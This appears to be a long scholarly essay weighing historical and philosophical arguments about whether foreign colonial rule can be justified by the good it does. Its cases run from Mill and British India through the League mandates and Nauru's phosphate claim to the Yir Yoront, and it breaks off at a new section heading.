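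*In Praise of Edmund Burke's Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (2020) singles out a passage in which Burke argues from natural equality. Since nobody has natural authority over anybody else, he reasoned, political power is artificial, and its holders ought to use it "ultimately for their benefit", meaning the benefit of the people under it. The same goes for a commercial monopoly, which shuts other people out. Such powers are "in the strictest sense a trust", and a trustee has to account for how he uses them. Parliament had granted the Company's charter, so Parliament could take it back. Burke set four conditions for doing so and thought the Company met them all: the matter had to be important, and the abuse had to be great, habitual, and incurable while the Company stayed as it was.

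Burke's argument does not depend on Indians being less advanced. He told the Commons that they had been a civilised people "whilst we were yet in the woods". His idea of power as a trust restricts those who already hold power, but gives nobody a reason to acquire it. That makes it easier to defend than the civilising mission, though it does not address how the Company gained its power, and ruling well does not legitimise power that was seized.

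Burke's trustee would also have answered to Parliament, in which no Indian sat or voted. The House of Lords rejected the bill. Burke later led the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, whom the Lords acquitted in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

### Improvement as a licence to rule

Mill worked on the government of India, though only from London. He joined the East India Company's head office in 1823, at seventeen, and stayed until Parliament ended Company rule in 1858. For about two decades he drafted its letters on relations with the Indian princes. In a passage from his autobiography included in Liberty Fund's *Mill on Politics & Society*, he valued the job for showing him when public measures "did not produce the effects which had been expected of them". He also defended the Company as its employee. In 1858 he wrote its case against abolition, including a long memorandum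 of the improvements it had made, from canals to the suppression of widow-burning.

*On Liberty* came out the following year. In it, Mill excluded "backward states of society" from the harm principle, comparing their members to people under age. He thought despotism over them was legitimate, "provided the end be their improvement" and it actually improved them. The exception ends once a people can improve through free and equal discussion.

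Mill set out the theory behind this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought societies pass through stages and must learn something at each one before they can reach the next. A people that obeys nobody must learn obedience, and a people used to obeying a master must learn to follow laws and act for itself. In his view, a good government suits a people's present stage and prepares them for the next. A backward people may by luck produce a great reforming monarch, but a more civilised country can supply good rulers one after another. He concluded that foreign rule is legitimate if it is what "most facilitates their transition to a higher stage of improvement".

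The word "most" makes the test stricter than the one in *On Liberty*. Foreign rulers have to do better than the alternatives, not just leave a people somewhat better off after fifty years. Mill did not think this easy. He warned that one nation could keep another as "a human cattle farm", and he thought British voters and ministers knew too little about India to govern it well. He preferred a permanent body of specialists, much like the Company that had just lost its powers.

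In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) Mill applied the same division to relations between states. He opposed invading a civilised country to give it free institutions, because he thought people who had not struggled for their freedom would not keep it. But he confined this rule to "an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe", for two reasons that appear in an extract published as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*. He argued that barbarians "will not reciprocate" and cannot be relied on to keep any rules. He also argued that they are at a stage when foreign conquest will probably benefit them, as he thought Roman conquest had benefited Gaul.

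Mill's claim about reciprocity fitted India badly. The Company had treaties with many Indian states, and some princes sent troops to help the British during the rebellion of 1857. The British themselves had upset settled expectations a few years earlier, when a governor-general refused to recognise princes' adopted heirs.

Mill's other reason is hard to reconcile with his view that freedom lasts only when people have won it themselves. If a people learns self-government by practising it, a foreign despotism denies them that practice. Mill could answer that Indians first had to learn other things, such as obedience to law. But they had lived under settled governments for centuries, including the Mughal empire of Akbar, whom Mill names as a model despot.

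The comparison with children does not help him much either, since it leaves the rulers to judge when their subjects have come of age. At least some Indians had met Mill's own test, the capacity to improve through free and equal discussion, decades before he wrote. The Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy argued in print against widow-burning from 1818, and later defended the Company's 1829 ban in London when its opponents appealed. Mill might reply that most Indians were not like Roy, but most English labourers in 1859 were not like Mill either, and he did not deny them liberty on that ground.

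The ban on widow-burning itself is a better example for Mill, since it saved women from death. It resembles the rescue of sacrificial victims that Vitoria defended, and the rescuers had Indian allies. But the ban did not require annexation. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) mentions that a treaty with the British obliged the ruler of Panna, a princely state, to abolish the practice.

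Mill's contemporary Richard Cobden, a politician and free-trade campaigner, rejected this approach. In *Nonintervention* he argued that no state may use force in another's domestic affairs "even to confer a benefit on it, without its own consent". Cobden was speaking about Hungary and Italy, but his rule makes no exception for peoples Mill called barbarians. Its drawback is that it would also forbid rescuing people by force when their own government consents to their killing.

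### Famine relief in the 1870s

Mill died in 1873, shortly before two famines that tested whether British rule met his condition. When the rains failed in Bihar that year, the government imported several hundred thousand tons of rice, mostly from Burma, and gave out relief generously. Very few people starved. Sir Richard Temple, the official in charge, was criticised for the expense and accepted the criticism.

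A much larger drought struck southern and western India in 1876. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple south with instructions to save money, and Temple cut the daily ration for men on relief works to a pound of grain and a small sum in cash. William Cornish, the sanitary commissioner of Madras, protested that this was too little for men doing heavy labour, and the government later raised it. Meanwhile, merchants kept exporting grain because Lytton refused to interfere with trade. Estimates of deaths by 1878 range from about 5.6 million to 9.6 million.

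The relief in Bihar shows that officials already knew how to prevent mass starvation and had the ships and railways to do it, but they chose to spend less. British taxpayers and newspapers could punish a viceroy for extravagance, but the people on the relief works had no such power. Defenders of the Raj can rightly point out that famines had struck India long before the British came, and that a commission set up after this famine drew up the Famine Codes, rules for relief that later governments used. Even with the Codes in place, famines between 1896 and 1900 killed millions more.

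### Directly ruled districts and princely states

Famines are single events, so a fairer test of Mill's condition would look at the effects of British government over generations. The economist Lakshmi Iyer saw a way to do this because the British never governed the whole of India themselves. In 1911 about 45 per cent of its area and 23 per cent of its people were in princely states, where Indian kings ran internal affairs and the British controlled defence and foreign policy. Since 1950 the former princely states and the areas the British had governed directly have had the same laws and administration.

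Between 1956 and 1987, the districts the British had ruled directly had more irrigation, used more fertiliser and got higher crop yields than the princely ones. This comparison alone doesn't show that British rule caused the difference, because the British had taken the better farmland. Their districts get about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, compared with less than 1,100 in the princely states.

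To get round this, Iyer used the policy that had upset the princes. Under his Doctrine of Lapse, Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Whether a ruler left an heir in those years has little to do with his state's soil or how many clinics it would have in 1981. In eight states, the ruler died without one. The British kept four of these states (Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur), which now make up sixteen districts. Of the 65 other states still independent in 1848, they annexed only three. The deaths therefore worked rather like a lottery for direct rule, and Iyer used them to estimate its effect.

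The advantage in farming disappeared. In 1981 and 1991 directly ruled districts had 37 per cent fewer villages with a middle school, 70 per cent fewer with a basic health post and 46 per cent fewer with a good road. In the early 1990s their infant mortality was about a third higher and their poverty rate nearly 40 per cent higher. Part of the gap dated from British rule. Iyer estimated that literacy in the 1911 census was three percentage points lower under direct rule, at a time when only about one Indian in twenty could read and write.

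A ruler's childless death might itself harm a state, for example through a disputed succession. To check this, Iyer looked at similar deaths between 1858 and 1884, after the British had abandoned the policy, and found no significant gap in overall provision. A more serious worry is that the estimate depends heavily on four annexed states. When she reassigned the lapses at random, a gap as large as her original estimate appeared about one time in twenty, right at the conventional threshold for significance.

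Heavier British taxation was not the cause, since the princes collected more in the 1890s, at 3.42 rupees a head against 2.47. Iyer puts more weight on incentives. A king expected to rule for life, while two-thirds of British district officers in 1936 had been in post for less than a year. Kings also risked losing their thrones, and the British deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 states she studied. Those states later did no better than British districts, which suggests that the quality of government mattered more than the nationality of the governor.

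In his essay on non-intervention, Mill argued that Britain was responsible for the misrule of the kings of Oudh because British troops had protected them from their own subjects, and that it should have annexed the state sooner. He was right about the responsibility, but Iyer's findings suggest that the threat of deposing bad kings did more good than replacing them with British officials. Some outside supervision may therefore have helped Indians, even though direct rule served them worse.

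The gaps did not last. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the comparison with later censuses and found no statistically significant differences in schools, health centres or roads by 2001. They credit Indian governments for deliberately building in neglected places. However, the estimated gap in middle schools was still about eight percentage points in 2001, down from about nine in 1991. By 2011 it was under one point.

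Studies of other outcomes disagree. Iyer and Weir list some that find faster recent growth in the former princely states, measured by satellite images of night lights, and others that find less inequality between castes and more power for women in directly ruled areas. Some of the studies they list find more private investment under direct rule, whereas Kundu and Vats (2021) find 8 to 10 per cent less. Direct rule may well have been worse for clinics and better for some women. Mill uses the single word "improvement" for all such outcomes, without making clear that judging British rule means choosing between them.

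### Longer rule and richer islands

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from small islands. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, collected data on 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans and found that those that had spent longer as European colonies were richer in 2000. Each additional century of colonial rule was associated with about 45 per cent more income per person, after allowing for latitude, area and ocean, and with lower infant mortality.

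Europeans might have colonised the most promising islands first, so Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns to account for this. Sailing ships kept to routes with steady winds, so Europeans found and settled the islands along them earlier, and wind has little to do with income now that ships have engines. Feyrer and Sacerdote got nearly the same figure, 44 per cent, when they used only the differences in colonial rule that wind patterns predict. Wind is not a strong predictor, though, as its F-statistic, the usual measure of strength, was 6, and economists generally want at least 10.

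Only the years of colonial rule after 1700 seemed to help. Feyrer and Sacerdote suggest that Europeans of the Enlightenment treated islanders better than Magellan's generation had. They contrast Magellan with James Cook, who worried that Europeans were corrupting the islanders and bringing them diseases.

Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, found serious errors in the working paper's data. The paper counts only 13 years of colonial rule for the Cook Islands, which supply ten of the 80 observations, though New Zealand ruled them from 1901 to 1965. It also gives Futuna and Mayotte, two poor French islands, an income of $21,776 a head, when the usual figures are between $2,000 and $4,000. Both kinds of mistake bias the result towards a positive link between years of colonial rule and income. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007), in a reply with the same title, defended the use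 of islands to study differences in income. The final version of their paper, published in 2009, still reports a robust positive relationship.

Even if the relationship is real, good colonial government may not explain it. Bertram suggests that a long colonial history may make it easier to emigrate and send money home, and may make the former ruler more generous with aid. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Bertram cites work by Kapur and Kim on India itself, where districts that had been under British rule for longer did worse in the twentieth century.

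Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that they measure the living standards only of people alive now. Puerto Rico had perhaps 60,000 Taíno people when Spaniards began to settle there in 1505, and 1,500 by 1530. Income per head in 2000 does not show whether colonisation was good for the Taíno. Mill's condition is that despotism must improve the people under it, and prosperity among the descendants of settlers and slaves does not meet that condition.

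### Gilley's defence of colonialism

In September 2017 the journal *Third World Quarterly* published *The Case for Colonialism* by Bruce Gilley, an American political scientist. Gilley claimed that Western colonialism was generally "both objectively beneficial and subjectively legitimate" in the places where it existed, meaning that it did people good and that they accepted it. According to Cato Unbound's *Foreign Rule and Colonial Fictions* (2017), he also proposed reviving it by bringing back colonial methods of government, recolonising some areas and founding new colonies, though with the consent of the people there.

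Retraction Watch's *Article defending colonialism draws rebuke, journal defends choice to publish* (2017) reports that fifteen members of the editorial board resigned. Gilley agreed to withdraw the article after threats against the journal's staff. *Academic Questions* reprinted it in 2018. James Stacey Taylor, a philosopher who rejects Gilley's conclusions, argues in *The Case Against the Case for Colonialism* (2018) that the article met none of the criteria for retraction and that critics should have rebutted it instead. That seems right, because withdrawing an article does not answer its arguments.

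Gilley lists schools, public health, roads, the abolition of slavery and better administration among the gains. Gilley (2021), a reply to critics also called *The Case for Colonialism*, concedes that the original article cited too little research on these gains and points to a bibliography of more than five hundred works. He includes the island study and research on Java by Dell and Olken, who found that areas near Dutch sugar factories, where the colonial government forced villages to grow cane, still have more industry and schooling. But he also praises a long essay by Heldring and Robinson, who conclude that colonialism held back development in Africa overall. If research he considers rigorous finds both benefits and harm, "generally beneficial" is too strong.

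Gilley's definition of colonialism also affects the result. He counts only colonies from the early nineteenth century onwards, which leaves out the conquest of the Americas and most of the Atlantic slave trade. He also leaves out the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908, on the ground that it was the king's private estate and not a Belgian colony. Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect rubber, and enormous numbers of people died. Gilley even calls Leopold's Congo the best argument for colonialism, since public oversight from Brussels improved matters. That argument has some merit, but Leopold got the Congo partly by promising other governments that he would suppress the slave trade and help its people, so a proposal for new humanitarian colonies has to address his example.

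Several critics accuse colonial governments both of disrupting societies and of doing too little for them, which Gilley considers a contradiction. Taylor rightly disagrees, since a government can break up local institutions and also fail to build clinics. Iyer's figures for India support the complaint about neglect more than the one about heavy taxes.

Gilley notes that people moved to areas under colonial rule, joined the colonial police and sent their children to colonial schools, and he takes this as evidence that the rule was legitimate. These choices show that people preferred some of what the colonists offered to the alternatives open to them, but not that they consented to be governed by foreigners. The political scientist Sahar Khan argues in *Libertarians Shouldn't Accept the Case for Colonialism* (Cato Unbound, 2017) from freedom itself, including freedom from foreign rule, an objection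 that would stand even if Gilley were right about the schools.

Gilley's plan to recolonise only where people agree would avoid much of this. With real consent, including a right to end the arrangement, it would hardly be colonialism. The hard question would be who may consent for a whole country.

### India without Britain

Mill's test is whether foreign rule improved a people more than the alternatives would have, so it depends on a history that never happened. Gilley also says that judging colonialism requires asking what would have happened without it. Opponents attacked him for this in a petition, *Call for Apology and Retraction from Third World Quarterly*, accusing him of concluding that the colonised would have stayed "primitive". The question is fair, and anyone who says that colonial rule made people poorer has to answer it too, but nobody should assume the answer.

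The studies cannot show what would have happened without colonial rule. Iyer compares stronger British control with weaker, and acknowledges this limit of her method. Feyrer and Sacerdote compare longer colonial rule with shorter. Every island in their data had been a colony, so in 2009 they described their result as "conditional on being colonized at all".

Gilley looks at countries that largely escaped modern colonialism, such as Ethiopia, Liberia, Thailand and China. If colonial rule caused poverty, he says, Ethiopia would be the economic miracle of Africa. But colonial rule could have made countries poorer even if some countries that escaped it are also poor. Thailand, which stayed independent, is far richer than neighbouring Burma, which the British ruled, but that does not prove that colonial rule caused poverty. Countries often stayed independent because they had strong armies, difficult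 terrain or rival empires on either side, and these affect wealth too. They also traded and fought with the empires around them, so we cannot tell from them what a world without colonies would have been like.

The evidence therefore does not show whether India would be richer or poorer today without British rule. Some narrower claims do not depend on knowing this. Directly ruled districts probably had worse schools, clinics and roads for decades than they would have had under princes whom the British supervised. Officials could have saved many of the people who starved in 1877, since the same government had prevented a similar disaster three years earlier. Among islands that were all colonies, those colonised for longer probably have higher incomes today, for reasons that remain unclear.

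The uncertainty counts more against defenders of British rule, because Mill treated despotism as wrong unless it produced a particular result, which puts the burden of proof on the despot. A critic who blames Britain for India's poverty needs the missing comparison as much as Gilley does, but a critic who only denies that Britain was justified in ruling India does not.

Foreign rule also does not deserve credit for everything that arrived while it lasted. Japan hired foreign engineers and teachers after 1868 and built railways without a foreign government. Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in England in 1798, and Iyer notes that the princely state of Mysore was vaccinating its people by 1806.

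## The League of Nations mandates and the end of trusteeship

Vitoria, Burke and Mill had not proposed that anyone outside the ruling country should judge whether foreign rule served the people under it. After the First World War, the victorious powers tried to provide such outside judgment by agreeing that the governments ruling certain conquered territories would report every year to the League of Nations on how they treated the inhabitants.

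### Article 22 and the three classes of mandate

The victors of the First World War had seized Germany's colonies in Africa and the Pacific and the Ottoman Empire's lands in the Middle East. In *Booked*, an interview with Shenk about her book *The Guardians* (2015), the historian Susan Pedersen said that all the occupying powers wanted to annex the German colonies, but that American opposition and revolts against colonial rule across the world made this impossible. The mandate was a compromise in which the conquerors governed and the League supervised them. Hibbeln (2013) notes in *Supervising Imperialism* that Britain and France did not hold official sovereignty over their African mandates.

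The terms are in Article 22 of the League's founding Covenant, which the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* reprints. It concerns peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world, whose well-being and development form "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" were to exercise "tutelage", or guardianship, over them on the League's behalf. The drafters sorted the territories by how far they thought the inhabitants had developed:

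- Class A covered Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Palestine. The League provisionally recognised their independence, subject to a foreign power's "advice and assistance" until they could stand alone.
- Class B covered most of German Africa. The foreign power governed directly, but had to allow freedom of religion, suppress the slave trade and the traffic in arms and liquor, build no military bases, and give all League members equal access to trade.
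- Class C covered South West Africa (now Namibia) and the Pacific islands. The foreign power could govern these under its own laws as "integral portions" of its territory.

Only the passage on class A mentions an end to the guardianship or the people's wishes about who their guardian should be. Even in class A, those wishes counted for little. France got Syria although an American commission had reported in 1919 that most Syrians strongly opposed a French mandate. Class C came close to annexation. *International Status in the Shadow of Empire* (2020), a history of Nauru by the legal scholar Cait Storr, traces the class to an uneasy bargain with Australia and South Africa, which had wanted to annex the territories.

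### Reports and petitions

The Permanent Mandates Commission, a small panel made up mostly of former colonial officials, examined each annual report with a representative of the ruling government present. It then advised the League's Council, where governments made the decisions. Inhabitants of the mandates could submit written petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about. In 1927 a British minister admitted to Parliament that the authorities in one British mandate had declined to forward a petition (Hansard, 1927).

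Pedersen explains that the Commission could neither hear petitioners in person nor send anyone to the territories to investigate. JTA's *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate* reports that it also refused to consider protests from Arab communities in Chile and Paris against the Balfour Declaration, Britain's promise to support a Jewish national home in Palestine, because they attacked the terms of the mandate itself. People under a mandate could therefore complain that the governing power was breaking the rules, but could not object to being under a mandate.

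New Zealand governed Samoa as a class C mandate. Olaf Nelson, a rich trader with a Swedish father and a Samoan mother, helped lead a movement for self-government called the Mau. About 90 per cent of Samoan men signed petitions in support, according to Pedersen. New Zealand banished Nelson, and the Commission condemned him. Nelson went to Geneva for the Commission's 1928 session. In *Samoa at Geneva*, a pamphlet on the proceedings, he protested that the Commission had refused to let him appear to defend his character and support his petition.

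In an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation, *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), Pedersen says that Samoa had representative institutions, a working economy and almost universal literacy, and could clearly have governed itself. Only one member of the Commission at the time, the Spaniard Leopoldo Palacios, could see that the Mau resembled the national movements of the Baltic states. Pedersen attributes the others' failure to see this to race. The historian Graham Hassall judges the Commission more favourably, finding that it examined every aspect of New Zealand's administration rather than giving its reports a perfunctory reading. Both can be right, because a commission can question an administration closely about schools and hospitals without ever asking whether the people it governs are ready to govern themselves.

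### What supervision achieved

Pedersen studied all fourteen mandated territories and the seven powers that governed them. She concludes that those powers generally governed mandates no differently from colonies, and no better. In his doctoral research in the 1930s, the African-American political scientist Ralph Bunche compared French mandates with French colonies and also found little difference for the Africans who lived there.

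Pedersen finds that the real effect of the mandates system was on international politics. When people in South West Africa, Syria and Samoa rose up against their new rulers, the League had to investigate, and newspapers around the world reported their grievances. Germany joined the League in 1926 and insisted that the governing powers were not sovereign in the mandates, although its officials admitted privately that they would have argued otherwise if they still had colonies. Governments that cared about opinion in Geneva sometimes changed their policies to avoid criticism, but the Commission had no means of compelling those that did not.

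Publicity also gave the ruling powers a reason to grant formal independence while keeping control. Britain secured Iraq's independence in 1932, but the Royal Air Force kept its airfields and British-dominated companies kept the oil. The Commission did not want to approve this because it doubted that Iraq would be truly independent. Iraqi nationalists accepted the deal because it was the only independence on offer. Pedersen calls the result "the creation of a client state", and it shows that foreign control can continue after foreign administrators leave.

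### The UN Charter and Resolution 1514

The United Nations took over most of the mandates after 1945 as "trust territories". Article 76 of its Charter made "progressive development towards self-government or independence" an aim for all of them, including those the League had allowed its members to govern as part of their own territory. A Trusteeship Council, divided equally between members that governed trust territories and members that did not, could hear petitioners and send missions to inspect the territories. These changes corrected the worst faults in the League's procedure. But the pace of progress towards self-government still depended on what suited "the particular circumstances" of each people, and the administering powers had the most say in judging those circumstances.

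By 1960 many former colonies had seats in the General Assembly, and forty-three African and Asian states proposed a declaration on colonial independence. The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records the debate. Britain's delegate said that about 500 million people had gained independence from British rule since 1939, and that very small territories had to think carefully about their future. Australia and New Zealand agreed with Britain that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase. Australia added that without its administration the people of eastern New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of advancement or self-government.

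The Assembly rejected this reasoning on 14 December 1960, when it adopted the declaration as Resolution 1514. The resolution affirms that all peoples have the right to self-determination, and calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers to dependent peoples, without conditions. Its third article rejects the tradition of tutelage, declaring that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine states voted in favour, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Australia and the United States. A Soviet amendment that would have set a deadline of the end of 1961 failed.

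The Congo seemed to show the danger of this rule. When Belgium left in June 1960, the country had at most about thirty university graduates, and within weeks the army mutinied and the richest province, Katanga, declared itself independent. Preparation matters, but Belgium had governed the Congo for more than fifty years and had chosen not to open universities to Africans until the 1950s. If a lack of preparation justified further rule, a guardian could stay for ever by neglecting its duties. The resolution removes that incentive, but it also means some independences will go badly. The harm is smaller than it looks, because a former ruler can still pay for schools and lend engineers after giving up power.

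The resolution was not binding in itself, since the Assembly can only recommend. In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, however, the International Court of Justice said that the resolution declared a right to self-determination in customary law. The sixth article limits this right by condemning any attempt to break up a country's territory, so the Congolese as a whole could claim independence from Belgium but the people of Katanga could not claim it from the Congo.

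### Phosphate on Nauru

Nauru, an island of 21 square kilometres in the central Pacific, had some of the world's richest deposits of phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Australian troops took it from Germany in 1914. At the peace conference Australia wanted to annex the island, but had to accept a class C mandate, held jointly with Britain and New Zealand. The mandate required the three governments to promote the inhabitants' well-being and social progress "to the utmost".

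The same governments had already agreed in July 1919 how to share the phosphate. Nauru described the arrangement in its application to the International Court of Justice, *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1989). Three British Phosphate Commissioners, one from each government, owned and ran the mines. They sold to the three countries at a price that covered only the costs of mining and administration. About two-thirds of the phosphate went to Australia. Each government promised not to interfere with the business. Australia appointed the island's administrator, and phosphate sales paid for the administration.

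In 1922 the Nauruans received threepence a ton, or 0.3 per cent of the value of the phosphate exported. Their share reached 5.1 per cent in 1939 and averaged about 6 per cent between 1948 and 1965. Nauru provisionally estimated that selling below the world price had cost it A$335 million in 1987 money. These figures come from Nauru as claimant, but Storr (2018) also writes that Australian farmers got cheap phosphate while Nauruan landowners received "grossly undervalued" royalties.

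German law on Nauru had provided for compensation to landowners whose land lost value through mining. Australia repealed that law and put nothing equivalent in its place. By 1967 miners had worked about a third of the phosphate land, leaving limestone pinnacles five to fifteen metres high where nobody could farm or build. The Nauruans had no independent legal or economic advice until 1964. Storr (2020) writes in *From Mandate to Trust Territory, 1947* that Australia defended a minimal reading of its obligations. Changing the mandate into a trusteeship in 1947 altered little, because the agreements of 1919 and 1923 stayed in force until 1965.

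Australia expected the Nauruans to leave when the phosphate ran out. It offered to resettle them on Curtis Island, off Queensland, as Australian citizens. In 1964 they turned the offer down, because Australia would not let them govern themselves there as a separate people.

### The case against Australia

From 1965 the Nauruans demanded that the three governments restore the land mined before Nauru received the profits. The UN gave them a hearing that the League had denied to Nelson. In 1966 the General Assembly told the administering governments to restore the island "irrespective of the cost involved", and the Nauruan delegation put that cost at A$91 million. The governments did not agree to pay. In 1967 they sold the industry to the Nauruans, and Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968. Its Head Chief, Hammer DeRoburt, accepted responsibility for land mined from July 1967, when the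 Nauruans began to receive the net proceeds, but not for land mined earlier.

In 1989 Nauru sued Australia. Australia replied, among other things, that Nauru had given up its claim before independence, that it had waited too long, and that the UN had discharged the trustees when it ended the trusteeship. The International Court of Justice rejected all three arguments in its full judgment, *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992). The judges found that everyone had known in 1967 that the dispute was unresolved, so ending the trust did not affect Nauru's rights. Australia also objected that Britain and New Zealand were not parties to the case. It lost on this point by nine votes to four, the closest vote in the case, according to the Court's own summary, *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992).

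The two governments settled after the Court had decided that it could hear the case, but before it decided whether Australia had broken its trust. The *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (PacLII, 1993) committed Australia to pay A$107 million: A$57 million by August 1994, and A$50 million over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. The International Court of Justice (1993) then recorded the parties' agreement to end the case. Nauru gave up all further claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand over the mandate, the trusteeship and the phosphate. Australia admitted no responsibility, and the agreement presents the money as an effort "to assist" Nauru with its future after phosphate. The settlement is a clear example of Kant's worry that the gifts of the fortunate may really be repayment.

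Nauru's government also did badly. It mined most of the remaining phosphate and lost much of the fund set up for later generations through poor investments, including a failed London musical. But the trustees had mined the island in the same way and kept most of the money, so their record gives no reason to think they would have looked after it better. This weakens any defence of trusteeship on the grounds that the Nauruans were not ready for independence.

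### What would be wrong with colonial rule that did good

Australia's rule over Nauru is easy to condemn because Nauruans lost so much by it. Several political philosophers have asked what, if anything, would have been wrong with it if Australia had paid the world price for the island's phosphate, restored the land and built excellent schools, but still governed without the Nauruans' agreement.

Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. She wants an account that does not depend on nationalism or on a people's prior right to its territory, since both are open to dispute. She draws on Kant, who thought that strangers may visit other peoples and offer to deal with them, but may not settle among them without a real agreement. On this view the excellent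 schools make no difference, because the Nauruans would still have had no equal part in deciding how Australia governed them.

A conqueror who offers equality poses a difficulty for Ypi's argument. If Australia had annexed Nauru by force and given every Nauruan a vote in Australian elections, the terms would have been equal, yet the annexation still seems wrong. Ypi can reply that the association must also begin on equal terms, so votes granted after a conquest come too late. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the right to refuse the terms rather than on the terms themselves. The Nauruans used that right when they turned down resettlement on Curtis Island, which came with equal citizenship.

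Ypi's account allows a great deal of help, provided that the recipients share in setting the terms. It would even allow a close political union if both sides entered it freely. In the debate on Resolution 1514, the American delegate claimed that Puerto Rico had freely entered such a union with the United States, but Cuba's delegate disagreed.

Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), doubts that Ypi has found anything peculiar to colonialism, because a local despot also denies people equal terms. For Valentini, a wrong specific to colonialism would have to involve overriding a political community that already governed itself. Someone who thinks that only individuals ultimately matter should add that overriding the community wrongs its members only if the community was organised in a way that respected them. People whose local despot is replaced by a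 foreign one suffer a serious wrong, but it may be the same wrong they suffered before.

Taken strictly, the condition excludes too much. Most British adults could not vote in 1857, but few people would deny that a well-meaning French conquest of Britain that year would have wronged them further. Valentini's view still does not permit such a conquest, because the new despot would also be denying people a say. The view is also useful to outsiders offering help, who often have to decide whose refusal counts. A dictator who turns away food or medicine has a weaker claim to speak for the hungry than a council they elected. Outsiders may then have good reason to get help to people despite the dictator, though this falls far short of taking over the government.

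Anna Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) compares three explanations of why the colonial powers had to leave. The first two are that they governed unjustly and that their subjects had no vote, but the powers could have corrected either fault and stayed. Stilz prefers the third, that colonised people could not affirm as their own the institutions that governed them. People have an interest in living under political arrangements that they value and help to sustain, and an outsider cannot satisfy that interest by governing well. This explains the Nauruans' choice better than the other two explanations do.

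But no people affirms its institutions unanimously. Many Katangans rejected the new Congolese state, and white Rhodesians rejected majority rule a few years later. If alienation from a government is enough to justify leaving it, every discontented minority has a claim, and Resolution 1514 stopped arbitrarily at colonial borders. Stilz limits the claim to groups that can maintain a government that protects basic rights, which excludes the white Rhodesians, who wanted to keep ruling a majority that lacked equal rights. Cases like Katanga are harder, because two groups may each reasonably wish to govern the same place. For many such groups, self-government within a larger state may be the best available option.

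Stilz's explanation also gives helpers a reason to care about the form of their help, not only its results. A foreign clinic that replaces the local health service may treat as many patients as one that answers to it, but may leave people with fewer institutions they can regard as theirs.

The Allied occupation of western Germany after 1945 is the hardest case for all three philosophers, because it was foreign rule without consent that did a great deal of good. Unlike the mandatory powers, the Allies could appeal to the defence of others, since Germany had attacked its neighbours, and did not have to rely on the Germans' own good. They also let Germans elect local councils within about a year and a federal parliament in 1949, whereas Samoa waited until 1962 for the independence its people had sought in the 1920s.

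## Steel axes among the Yir Yoront of northern Australia

Colonial rulers usually combined help with government, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the help itself. The effect of the steel axes that missionaries gave to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in Queensland, is easier to judge, because the Yir Yoront wanted the axes and most of them still lived in the bush, where no missionary or official gave them orders. Yet Lauriston Sharp, an American anthropologist who worked in the area between 1933 and 1935, thought that the axes and other European goods would destroy their culture. His study appeared in *Human Problems in Technological Change* (Spicer, 1952), a casebook for people who introduce new techniques to other societies. Journals and textbooks reprinted it many times, among them *Practical Anthropology*, as *Steel Axes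 for Stone-Age Australians* (Sharp, 1960).

Outsiders with guns had reached the area long before the missionaries came. In 1864 cattlemen driving a herd north shot about thirty people there. From about 1900 ranchers to the south made raids to abduct workers, and killed a number of Yir Yoront on one of them. Seventy years after the 1864 shooting, Sharp heard nothing about it, though according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), another scholar, Nonie Sharp, reported that local people remembered it well. The government eventually closed a strip of coast to white settlers and sponsored missions there, partly to regulate how whites treated Aboriginal people. The Anglican mission that supplied the axes opened in 1915, about three days' march from the heart of Yir Yoront country.

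### Who owned the stone axes

The Yir Yoront had no metal of their own. Only adult men made axes, by binding and gumming a stone head into a handle of bent wood. Anyone could gather the wood, bark and gum, but the flat coastal country had no suitable stone. The stone came from quarries about 400 miles to the south, along a chain of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave his southern partner a dozen spears, many tipped with stingray barbs, for one axe head. A hundred and fifty miles further south, a man could get an axe head for a single barbed spear, so men in the middle of the chain profited by passing spears south and axe heads north. Partners mostly met in the dry season, at large gatherings for initiations and other ceremonies.

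Women used the axes more than men did, because they cut the firewood that kept each family's fire burning day and night. But a wife had to borrow an axe from her husband, and an unmarried woman from her older brother or father. Men spoke of "my axe", while women and children said "your axe" or "his axe". Young men had to borrow from their elders too. No two Yir Yoront dealt with each other as exact equals, and Sharp thought the constant borrowing reminded everyone that men ranked above women and the old above the young.

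The axe also had a place in religion. Each of about two dozen clans had its own totems, which were things, creatures and activities that its myths linked to its ancestors at the beginning of the world. The stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and only men of that clan could represent it in ceremonies. The Yir Yoront believed that the present world copied the ancestors' world. Sharp illustrated the strength of this belief with canoes. The Yir Yoront knew that people 45 miles to the north made canoes from bark, and they had the same materials. They still crossed crocodile-infested water clinging to logs, because their own ancestors had had no canoes.

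### Axes for everyone

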